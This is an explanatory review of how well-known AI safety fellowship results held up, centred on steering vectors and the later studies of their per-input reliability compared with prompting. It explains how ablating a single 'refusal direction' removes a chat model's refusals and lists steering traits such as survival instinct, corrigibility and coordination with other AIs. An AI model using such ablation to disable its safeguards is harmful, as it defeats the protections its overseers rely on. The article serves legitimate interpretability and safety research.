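# How well-known results from AI safety fellowships held up to later testing

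## The fellowships, their best-known results, and how a result can fail

In an AI safety fellowship, participants, many of them new to the field, spend a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work now consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The fellowships exist partly to train people, but their projects have also produced several widely cited findings about how language models behave. The earliest are now three years old, so other researchers have had time to test them.

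MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or SERI MATS in its early years) places fellows with individual mentors or with groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team and Redwood Research. MATS's *summer 2026* page announces its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows in that cohort work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, mentors contribute one to two hours a week, plus messages in between. Mentor and fellow usually choose the research direction together, and about a month in, the fellow writes a short plan covering the danger the project addresses and what it will deliver.

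Anthropic, which develops Claude, launched the Anthropic Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, each matched with a mentor from the company, and later opened places to technical applicants "regardless of previous experience". Fellows work mostly with openly available models and public interfaces, with the goal of producing a public output such as a paper submission. This makes later testing easier, since outsiders can get much the same materials. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), a follow-up to one of the Anthropic fellows' results, came from LASR Labs, a similar programme in London.

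### Five results and their programmes

People often speak of the results below as fellowship results. The papers' own author notes and acknowledgements support that description to very different degrees.

- Steering vectors, December 2023. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, claimed that adding a fixed vector to a chat model's internal activity turns a chosen behaviour up or down. They thank the MATS team for its support but identify no author as a fellow.
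- The refusal direction, June 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claimed that one direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began the project in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Arditi and Aaquib Syed continued it in MATS. Two of the other authors took part as mentors, one in each programme, and the notes name no programme for the remaining two.
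- The reversal curse, September 2023. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, claimed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn to answer the question that runs from B to A. They thank SERI MATS "for extensive support" without saying who, if anyone, was a fellow.
- Out-of-context reasoning, September 2023 and June 2024. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, claimed that a model can act on facts from its training that the prompt does not contain. Their thanks to SERI MATS are the same, again with no fellows named. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) extended the claim to facts that no single training document states. Three of its authors did the work in another programme, the Astra Fellowship at Constellation.
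- Subliminal learning, July 2025. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, claimed that a model can pick up another model's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Alex Cloud and Minh Le carry the Anthropic Fellows affiliation, and their six co-authors do not.

The link is explicit in three of the six papers, and the other three have only a line of thanks. Owain Evans is an author of four of the papers, all but the two on steering and refusal. Nina Panickssery, first author of the steering paper, mentored the refusal project in its SPAR phase. These results therefore come from a small, connected group of projects, most of them with established researchers among the authors.

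### Activations and directions

The steering and refusal results depend on a way of reading and altering what happens inside a model while it runs. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current numbers, computes something from them and adds the outcome back in. Researchers call the numbers inside a running model its activations, and the running list that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. If x is the residual stream for one token at the start of a layer, then at the end of the layer it is

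x + (attention output) + (MLP output).

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, then transforms the sum so far. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that Panickssery and colleagues used, but two are enough for an illustration.

Suppose two harmful requests produce residual stream activations of (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (1, 1). The harmful average is (3, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), so the difference in means is (2, 0). This difference is a guess at how the model internally separates the two kinds of request, and here only the first number carries the distinction. Arditi and colleagues computed such differences from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions, then picked the one that changed refusals best on a separate validation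 set. Panickssery and colleagues used matched pairs, running the same multiple-choice question once ending in the letter for "yes" and once in the letter for "no". One such question asked whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Only the final letter differs within a pair, so subtracting should cancel most of what is irrelevant.

Once researchers have such a vector r, they can add it to the activations v while the model runs. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) gives the operation as

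v′ = v + αr,

where the number α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. In the toy case, adding r once to the harmless activation (1, 3) produces (3, 3), whose first number matches the harmful average. A vector used like this is a steering vector. When Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether people should eat only dessert, adding a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at strength 2 produced an enthusiastic yes. At strength −2 the model declined to recommend the diet.

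Removing a direction is a different operation. Let u be r shrunk to length one, which is (1, 0) in the example. Directional ablation computes how far an activation x extends along u and subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − (u·x)u.

Ablation turns the harmful activations (4, 1) and (2, 3) into (0, 1) and (0, 3), leaving nothing along the direction. Adding r at strength −1 would instead have given (2, 1) and (0, 3), because addition moves every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the feature it already had. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* lists this as one of the main limitations of steering by addition. Arditi and colleagues applied ablation at every layer and token position so that the model could not restore the direction later in its computation. Researchers can use addition to test whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation to test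 whether the behaviour depends on it.

### Fine-tuning, teachers and students

The other three results concern what a model learns from training. Fine-tuning means further training a model, which has already learned from a large body of text, on a small, chosen dataset. This changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its computations. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a work called *A Journey Through Time*, and then asked the models about those people. Since the people do not exist, a correct answer can only come from the fine-tuning or from luck.

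A test of out-of-context reasoning uses the same set-up with one more step. In *Taken out of context*, the training documents state that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt asks how Latent AI's chatbot would answer a question about the weather, without mentioning Pangolin or German. To reply in German, the model must combine the two facts from its training without writing out any reasoning.

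Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, as Berglund and colleagues did with Llama-7b in the reversal-curse experiments. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to selected weight matrices in the model's layers. It builds each addition by multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one. The dimension these two matrices share is called the rank, and it limits how many independent directions the update can use. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two smaller matrices at rank 8 hold only 65,536 together. At rank 1, the update can push the matrix's output along just one direction, though by an amount that varies with the input. Companies that sell fine-tuning do not always disclose which method they use. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA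 Artifact* (2026) notes this about OpenAI's service, which Cloud and colleagues used for many of their experiments.

Subliminal learning adds a second model. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Cloud and colleagues made a teacher from a base model, for example by telling it in a prompt that it loves owls. The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. To exclude any mention of owls, the researchers discarded outputs that broke a strict format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

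### Five ways to doubt a result

A critic who says that one of these findings "doesn't hold up" may mean any of five things. Each claim requires different evidence, and confirming or refuting one settles little about the others.

The simplest failure is that a result does not reproduce, meaning that someone reruns the experiment with the same or nearly the same materials and gets a different outcome. Published code makes rerunning easier, and the steering, refusal and reversal-curse papers all included it. Experiments on models available only through a company's interface are harder to reproduce. *Connecting the Dots* relied mainly on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it lists among its limitations the lack of access to the models' architecture, their training data and the fine-tuning algorithm. Outsiders can send the same requests to such a service but cannot check that the company processes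 them in the same way.

A result may also reproduce perfectly but fail to generalize to other models, data, prompts or traits. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (weights), and warned that the finding might not extend to untested models, especially larger proprietary ones. If another model behaves differently, the claim has to be narrowed, but the original 13 measurements are unaffected.

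The explanation for a result can also fail, even if the result itself holds. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. They suspected that the order of names in the training text caused this gap, but they could not see that text and called their conclusions from this experiment tentative. A better explanation would not change the gap they measured. Similarly, the researchers who found the refusal direction conceded that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

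A method offered as a tool should be compared with simpler ones. A steering vector may work as described and still be pointless if a sentence of instructions works better. Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with written instructions and with fine-tuning, and acknowledged that more effort on either alternative might have reduced steering's advantage. This comparison hardly applies to the reversal curse, which nobody proposed as a method.

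These complaints are easy to confuse, and papers' titles can add to the confusion. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes when subliminal learning occurs and why, which are questions of generalization and explanation. A quick reader could take the title to mean that the effect never existed, but the paper's background section accepts that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in several OpenAI models and that another group found it in a Google model.

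The remaining complaint is overclaiming, which means that a paper's title or abstract asserts more than its data showed, judged by what the researchers knew and conceded when they published. Later evidence alone cannot show that a paper overclaimed. For example, researchers who tested 13 models and said so did not overclaim just because a new model breaks the pattern. A title that went beyond its paper's data was still an overclaim, even if someone else later supplied the missing evidence.

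A limitation stated in the abstract narrows a paper's claim, whereas one stated only near the end shows that the researchers knew about a problem and left it out of the part most people read. *Connecting the Dots* is hard to fault on this standard, because its abstract calls the ability unreliable, particularly for smaller models learning complex structures. The abstract of *Taken out of context* also says that success depends on the training set-up.

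The steering paper's claim looks easier to challenge. According to the abstract, the method gives "precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior", but in the paper's own results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

The refusal paper is harder to judge. Its title refers to language models in general, but the abstract specifies 13 open models, and the limitations section describes the work as "more of an existence proof" that such a direction exists. Finding a direction whose removal stops refusals doesn't quite show that refusal works through that direction alone. The reversal-curse title is just as general, but the first sentence of the abstract restricts the claim to auto-regressive models, the broad family that predicts text one token at a time. Berglund and colleagues also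 acknowledged that it is difficult to prove a negative rigorously, since a training set-up they had not found could always make the curse go away.

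## How reliably steering vectors change behaviour from one input to the next

Panickssery and colleagues claimed "precise control" over a model's behaviour, but the scores they published are averages over 50 test questions. An average can rise even when steering lowers the scores on many of the individual questions. Checking the claim therefore requires looking at individual inputs, which other researchers did later.

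### Building and adding the vector

The method is contrastive activation addition (CAA). An older technique, activation addition, used the difference between a single pair of prompts, and Panickssery and colleagues note that it did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. They instead averaged over many pairs, between 290 and 1,000 per behaviour, so that the quirks of individual questions would cancel out. They covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making things up, or going along with a false premise), corrigibility (letting people correct or change the model), myopic reward (taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later), coordination with other AIs, and survival instinct. Most of the questions came from test sets Anthropic had already published, but GPT-4 wrote those for hallucination and refusal.

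The vector is the difference in means over these pairs, in which one question ends first with the letter (A or B) of the answer that shows the behaviour and then with the other letter. For N questions, the vector at a given layer is

v = (1/N) × Σ [a(question, behaviour letter) − a(question, opposite letter)],

where a(…) is the residual stream at the final letter. To choose the layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried every one at strengths of +1 and −1. Layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. They scaled the seven vectors to a common length and added the chosen one at every token position after the user's prompt. Building a vector took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

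They also plotted the activations, which always split into two clusters according to whether the final letter was A or B. About a third of the way through the layers, a second split appeared, based on whether the answer showed the behaviour. A good steering vector should follow only the second split.

### The original scores

Panickssery and colleagues scored the vectors in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the score is the average probability the model assigns to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 questions not used to build the vector. In the open-ended test, GPT-4 rates the model's written answers from 0 to 10. These are the results for Llama 2 7B with the vector subtracted (−1), absent (0) and added (+1).

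| Behaviour | Multiple choice, −1 | 0 | +1 | Open-ended, −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
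| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Subtracting each behaviour's vector lowered all seven multiple-choice scores, and adding it raised five, some by a lot. But adding the sycophancy vector made sycophantic answers less likely, as it did in the larger model, and adding the myopia vector did almost nothing. In the open-ended ratings, myopia and sycophancy moved as intended, but refusal hardly moved in either direction, and subtracting the coordination vector produced more coordination than leaving the model alone. In each format, twelve of the fourteen changes went in the intended direction.

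(The survival-instinct label seems to run backwards. GPT-4's instructions gave a 10 to answers that accepted being shut down, and with the vector added the model replied "Please feel free to unplug me.")

These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that CAA can "consistently steer" the multiple-choice results "for all tested behaviors". The claim about general ability is better supported. On a sample of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

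Panickssery and colleagues listed several limits of their work, but variation from one input to the next was not among them. GPT-4's ratings can change with the wording of its instructions, although a sample that they checked by hand agreed well with the ratings. Larger multipliers degraded the text, so they used small ones. They searched for the best layer at one fixed strength and did not try a different strength for each layer.

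### Measuring one input at a time

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured that variation in two chat models, the same Llama 2 7B and the larger Qwen 1.5 14B. Their 40 datasets included the AI-risk and sycophancy questions from the original work, a truthfulness test, and a random selection of persona questions about topics such as religion, politics and personality. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector and 50% to test it. A typical dataset had 1,000 questions, which gave them 500 test questions, ten times as many as Panickssery and colleagues had.

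They also changed the measure. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns all the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is

m = logit(behaviour letter) − logit(opposite letter).

If these two letters are the only candidates, a logit difference of m gives the behaviour letter a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)). A difference of 0 gives 50%, +2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. The size of a vector's effect is easier to see in logit differences than in probabilities, because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1.

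Tan and colleagues measured the logit difference, m, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to +1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope steerability. A slope of 1.5 means that each extra unit of strength adds 1.5 to m. A slope near zero means that the vector has almost no effect. If the slope is negative, increasing the strength lowers m, and the input is called anti-steerable.

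Suppose that adding a vector changes the logit difference by +2.0 on one question, +1.0 on another and −0.6 on a third. The average change is +0.8, so the vector appears to work. But the average doesn't show that the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on one of the three questions.

For every behaviour, steerability varied widely across inputs and was negative for some of them. Steering worked well on a corrigibility dataset that the original paper had also used, with most inputs in a single cluster around a high median. Inputs for myopic reward, another of the original seven behaviours, formed two separate clusters. For several datasets, steerability was negative for almost half of the inputs, and many behaviours barely responded to steering on the median input. The choice of layer does not explain these failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst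 datasets, almost all of them had the same best layer as before.

Steering can push the model away from the target behaviour on an anti-steerable input without changing its answer. If the logit difference falls from 4.0 to 3.4, the probability of the behaviour letter drops from 98% to 97% and the answer stays the same. If it falls from 0.2 to −0.4, the probability drops from 55% to 40% and the answer flips. A count of anti-steerable inputs includes both cases, so "almost half" is not the share of answers that steering flipped. It means that, in those datasets, steering was nearly as likely to push the model away from the behaviour as towards it on any given question.

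### A preference for certain answers

Part of the variation between inputs comes from which letter or word stood for the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options so that A and B, and "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers, stood for the behaviour equally often, but the vectors still worked better with some answers than with others. They generally steered more easily towards "Yes" than towards "No". Whether A or B was easier depended on the dataset. The corrigibility questions steered more easily towards B, and a set about self-awareness more easily towards A.

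In an invented example of this effect, a vector adds 1.0 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour and 1.5 in favour of answering "Yes". The total change is +2.5 on questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour, and 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 on questions where "No" does. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average change looks good at +1.0, even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable.

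The bias that Tan and colleagues found affects how far the vector moves the model from its starting point. Language models are also known to favour some answer positions over others, but that affects the starting point itself, and researchers can correct for it by adjusting the scores. Such adjustments do not remove the bias in the vector's effect, and neither did balancing the data, which Tan and colleagues had already done. In some datasets the two preferences account for a large part of the variation between inputs, while in others most of it remains unexplained.

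This counts against the original result because it suggests that some vectors carry a good deal besides the behaviour they are named after. It also suggests, in the result's favour, that some of the unreliability comes from the multiple-choice format, since a free answer has no letter A or B to prefer. Tan and colleagues tested only multiple choice, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The open-ended ratings from Panickssery and colleagues are also averages, so they can't show how consistently steering works from one input to the next.

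### When the prompt changes

In practice, developers would use a vector under many prompts, most of them unlike the ones that produced it. Tan and colleagues imitated this by adding a sentence for or against the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, for instance, the added sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. They built the vector under a neutral prompt in some tests, but in the harder ones they built it under a system prompt that pushed one way and then tried it on user messages that pushed the other way.

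Steering worked fairly well when the prompts were changed. The rank correlation between datasets' steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the datasets kept exactly the same order. The effects were smaller on average under changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. The order was also similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.77, even though they differ in size, architecture and training data. Comparisons with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

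Whether a vector works or fails under one prompt, it tends to do the same under another. Vectors transferred less well between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under them. This correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but it is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

### Why some behaviours steer badly

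Tan and colleagues could not say why some vectors failed. They suggested that the datasets might be too small or poor in quality, that the model might not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that one label might cover several behaviours. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause using Llama 2 7B and 36 multiple-choice datasets.

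Joschka Braun and colleagues first found the same problem. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. This is close to a straight reproduction, because they followed Tan and colleagues' choice of model, layer and datasets. It isn't wholly independent, since Braun and Daniel Tan had written together about steering vectors the year before.

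The unreliability might come from the prompt used to build the vector, so Braun and colleagues varied three parts of it: whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether there were five worked examples. They tested seven of the eight combinations, because a prompt with none of the three gives no contrast to subtract. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly better than the rest.

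The resulting vectors nevertheless pointed in quite different directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors built from the same questions with different prompts. So changing the prompt could turn the vector by almost a right angle, while overall performance stayed much the same. If each behaviour has one true direction in the model, many of these vectors must also have large components in other directions.

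Agreement within the data was a better predictor of how well steering worked. Each question gives a difference between the model's activations for two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose three questions give differences of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Their average is (2, 0), and their cosine similarities to it are 0.89, 0.89 and 1. Differences of (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (1, −2) have an average in the same direction, (1, 0), but their similarities to it are 1, −0.45 and 0.45, so the vector points away from the second question's difference. Braun and colleagues found that the individual differences lined up with the average in the datasets that steered best, while in the worst ones they were scattered, and some were at right angles to the average.

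The other predictor was separation. Draw a straight line through the average positive activation and the average negative one, then mark where each individual activation falls along it. The measure of separation is

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋)),

which is the distance between the two groups divided by their typical spread. Braun and colleagues set the averages at +1 and −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, then d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is only 1 and a good many activations fall on the wrong side. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

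Both measures are practical because researchers can compute them before steering. The evidence for them is correlational and comes from 36 datasets in a single model. Braun and colleagues say that other models and free-text tasks still need checking.

In a master's thesis from the same project, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors from random samples of 15 to 150 question pairs, 25 times at each size, and compared them with a vector built from 500 pairs. With 100 pairs, the similarity was above 0.9 in most datasets, and with 150 it was above 0.95. This is evidence against the idea that the vectors were unreliable because the datasets were too small. Collecting more questions of the same kind would mostly produce the same bad vector, although poor questions could still be to blame.

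Braun also offers the bolder explanation that adding one fixed vector is too simple an operation to match behaviours that the model often represents non-linearly. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because a behaviour can be linear and still steer badly under CAA. CAA uses the line between two averages, which isn't always the best straight line for telling the groups apart. In one diagram in the thesis, two clouds of points overlap along that line, but a different straight boundary separates them fairly well.

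Adding a constant vector may also make steering unreliable, because the vector is the same however much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* lists this limitation. Braun and colleagues doubt that their own findings apply to methods that do more than add a constant.

Tan and colleagues explain that any continuous function looks roughly straight over a small enough distance, so a vector that works on questions like its training data shows only that the representation is linear near those inputs. The stronger hypothesis, that a concept has a single direction everywhere in the model, requires vectors to keep working when the prompts and inputs change, and results so far are mixed.

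### Steering under deployment-like stress

Most steering benchmarks, such as AxBench, test under clean conditions. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed *FaithSteer-BENCH* to test whether steering would still work in deployment. They chose one steering strength for each method on separate calibration data, then kept it fixed through every later test. Their main tables cover CAA and three other methods of finding a vector, on eight behaviours and four models: the two Llama 2 chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B.

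A method has to pass three gates.

- Control: on ordinary questions, the average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and must be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the variance across inputs must not exceed 0.02.
- Ability: accuracy on general tests may fall by no more than 0.02.
- Robustness: the method must keep at least 80% of its ordinary score under the worst of several disturbances. These include assigning the model a role, imposing a stance on it, relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable-looking string of characters.

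Ding and colleagues applied all three gates to refusal, testing CAA and one rival method in each of the four models. All eight combinations failed the control gate. Only CAA passed the ability gate, and it did so in every model. The only combination to pass the robustness gate was CAA in Gemma 7B.

These verdicts depend heavily on where the thresholds are set. In Llama 2 7B, CAA raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.65 to 0.77. That is above the required level, but CAA still failed, partly because the gain was 0.12 rather than the required 0.15. A model that started above 0.85 could never pass, because a gain of 0.15 would take the probability above 1. Ding and colleagues say they set the thresholds by inspecting results on separate development data and choosing conservative cut-offs.

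The robustness gate has a more serious flaw. In all eight cases the worst score matches the Base64 score, and the steered models scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on Base64, roughly what guessing would give. These fairly small models may not read Base64 well enough to answer the question, with or without steering. The main stress table has no scores for an unsteered model on the same encoded questions, so readers can't tell from it whether the steering failed or the models couldn't read the questions.

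Gemma's pass also depends on measuring robustness as a share of the original score. Its refusal score fell from 0.58 on ordinary questions to 0.48, so it kept 83% of the original. Llama 2 7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and kept 66%. The only pass for robustness therefore went to the CAA model with the lowest initial refusal score.

The milder disturbances are more informative. Assigning a role raised CAA's refusal score from 0.75 to 0.86 in the larger Llama model and lowered it from 0.66 to 0.61 in Qwen. Imposing a stance lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 0.77 to 0.63, slightly below its score on ordinary questions without steering. Relabelling the options changed the Llama scores for refusal by only 0.02. In a separate test, when Ding and colleagues built the vectors from a tenth of the data, the score in Llama 2 7B rose slightly for refusal but fell from 0.78 to 0.69 for hallucination. The surrounding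 prompt clearly affects the scores, but it is hard to say how much of each change comes from the vector and how much from the prompt's own effect on the model.

Ding and colleagues' benchmark also reports a variance, which they define in two different ways. Only one definition, the variance of the change in probability across inputs, fits the zeros they report for unsteered models. If they used that definition, CAA's average gain of 0.12 on refusal in Llama 2 7B came with a standard deviation of about 0.22 across inputs, nearly twice the average gain. This agrees with what Tan and colleagues found using a different method.

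### Which of the original claims are in trouble

The best support for the original paper comes from the same benchmark. On ordinary questions, CAA raised the average probability of the target answer in all 32 pairings of the four models with the eight behaviours, by between 0.02 and 0.19. The Llama 2 7B figures for corrigibility and hallucination are identical for every method, which looks like a copying error, so it is safer to count 31. Two of the four models, Qwen and Gemma, come from families that Panickssery and colleagues did not test. In the two Llama models, steering with CAA lowered the score on each of four general tests by less than half a percentage point on average.

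So the central finding still holds: adding a difference-in-means vector to a chat model's activations shifts its average behaviour, usually in the intended direction and with little loss of ability. The later work also doesn't contradict the claim that making a vector takes few resources, and Braun's sampling test suggests that 100 or 150 question pairs are usually enough for a stable vector.

CAA cannot give "precise control over the degree" of a behaviour if the same steering strength increases the behaviour on one input and decreases it on the next. The abstract's claim that CAA "accurately steers model outputs" has the same problem.

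Judged by what the researchers knew when they published, only some of this was overclaiming. The claim of consistent steering for all tested behaviours was already too strong, since their own tables contained exceptions for sycophancy and myopic reward. Panickssery and colleagues could also have found the anti-steerable inputs by checking questions individually, but nothing in the paper suggests that they had. Most of the 40 datasets that Tan and colleagues used concern behaviours outside the original seven. Failures on those show that the method has a narrower range than people hoped, but they don't contradict the original measurements.

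A steering vector that shifts behaviour the wrong way on a third of inputs can still be good enough for a researcher who wants to change a model's average tendency across a large test set, but not for a developer who relies on it to keep a chatbot honest in each conversation.

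## Steering compared with prompting, and whether a trait vector affects only its trait

Even a steering vector that worked on every input would have to be compared with prompting, which is much simpler. A vector named "sycophancy" might also change either sycophancy alone or something broader that includes it. Tan and colleagues measured only a vector's effect on its own target, so their results leave both questions open.

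### Steering against a written instruction

Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with prompting for seven behaviours. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a far larger comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two per model. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from a public list of features found in Gemma with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained, without labels, to break another model's activations down into many separate features.

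For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include it, and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma served as the contrast. Each method could be tested on two tasks. Detection meant distinguishing texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, including some that use a related word in another sense. Steering meant making Gemma work the concept into its answers to everyday instructions. For prompting, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction for each concept, then put that instruction before the request.

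A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the request (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer that is fluent and full of bridges but ignores the request has ratings of 2, 0 and 2. An ordinary average would give it 1.33, but here it gets nothing. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5.

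The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text that contains the concept above a randomly chosen text that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. These scores are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
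| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored nearly four times as high as difference in means at steering, and the gap was wider on the larger of the two Gemma models. Prompting scored 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger, while difference in means scored 0.24 on both. Prompting scored higher even though Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every vector and kept the best one for each concept, an advantage that prompts did not have.

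The benchmark puts difference in means at a disadvantage in other ways too. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs that differ in a single letter. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote one side of the contrast and Gemma the other, mostly in reply to different instructions, so the vector may also contain differences between the two models' writing. The concepts are also a poor match for traits such as corrigibility, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the list leans towards individual words and misses more abstract ideas. The result is evidence against steering as a general substitute for prompting, but weaker evidence about any particular behaviour from the original paper.

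The low score for sparse autoencoders is in dispute. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders score close to LoRA if researchers use labelled data to select and name the features. But prompting scored well above LoRA.

### Steering that copies a prompt

Like steering, an instruction works by changing a model's activations. To measure this change, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took responses that a model had written under an instruction, ran the same text through the model without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For sycophancy in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token.

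They therefore trained a vector z together with a rule that sets its strength at each token:

x′ = x + α·λ(x)·z, where λ(x) = max(0, w·x + b).

Steering adds nothing at a token where w·x + b is −0.3, and adds 1.2αz at a token where it is 1.2. Training adjusts z, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those that the instruction produced.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering methods with prompting on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), using data from the persona-vector work described below. Stronger steering usually produces more of the trait but less coherent text, so a method can score well merely because it was tested at a strength that made the text less coherent. To prevent this, they searched for the strength at which each steering method's text was as coherent as the prompted text. The table gives the average trait score out of 100 at that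 level of coherence.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

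At equal coherence, difference-in-means steering reached between a third and a half of prompting's score. With a looser coherence target of 80 out of 100, its score in Qwen rose from 34.8 to 74.8, above prompting's. Steering could easily have appeared better than prompting in a comparison that ignored coherence.

The last two rows are more encouraging for steering, which roughly matched or beat prompting when applied at every layer. Fixed vectors did almost as well as those with varying strength. These results weaken Braun's suggestion that adding a fixed vector is too simple an operation to control behaviour. Much of the trouble seems to come from how researchers find the vector and from adding it at only one layer. But these results are again averages, so they don't show how many inputs were anti-steerable.

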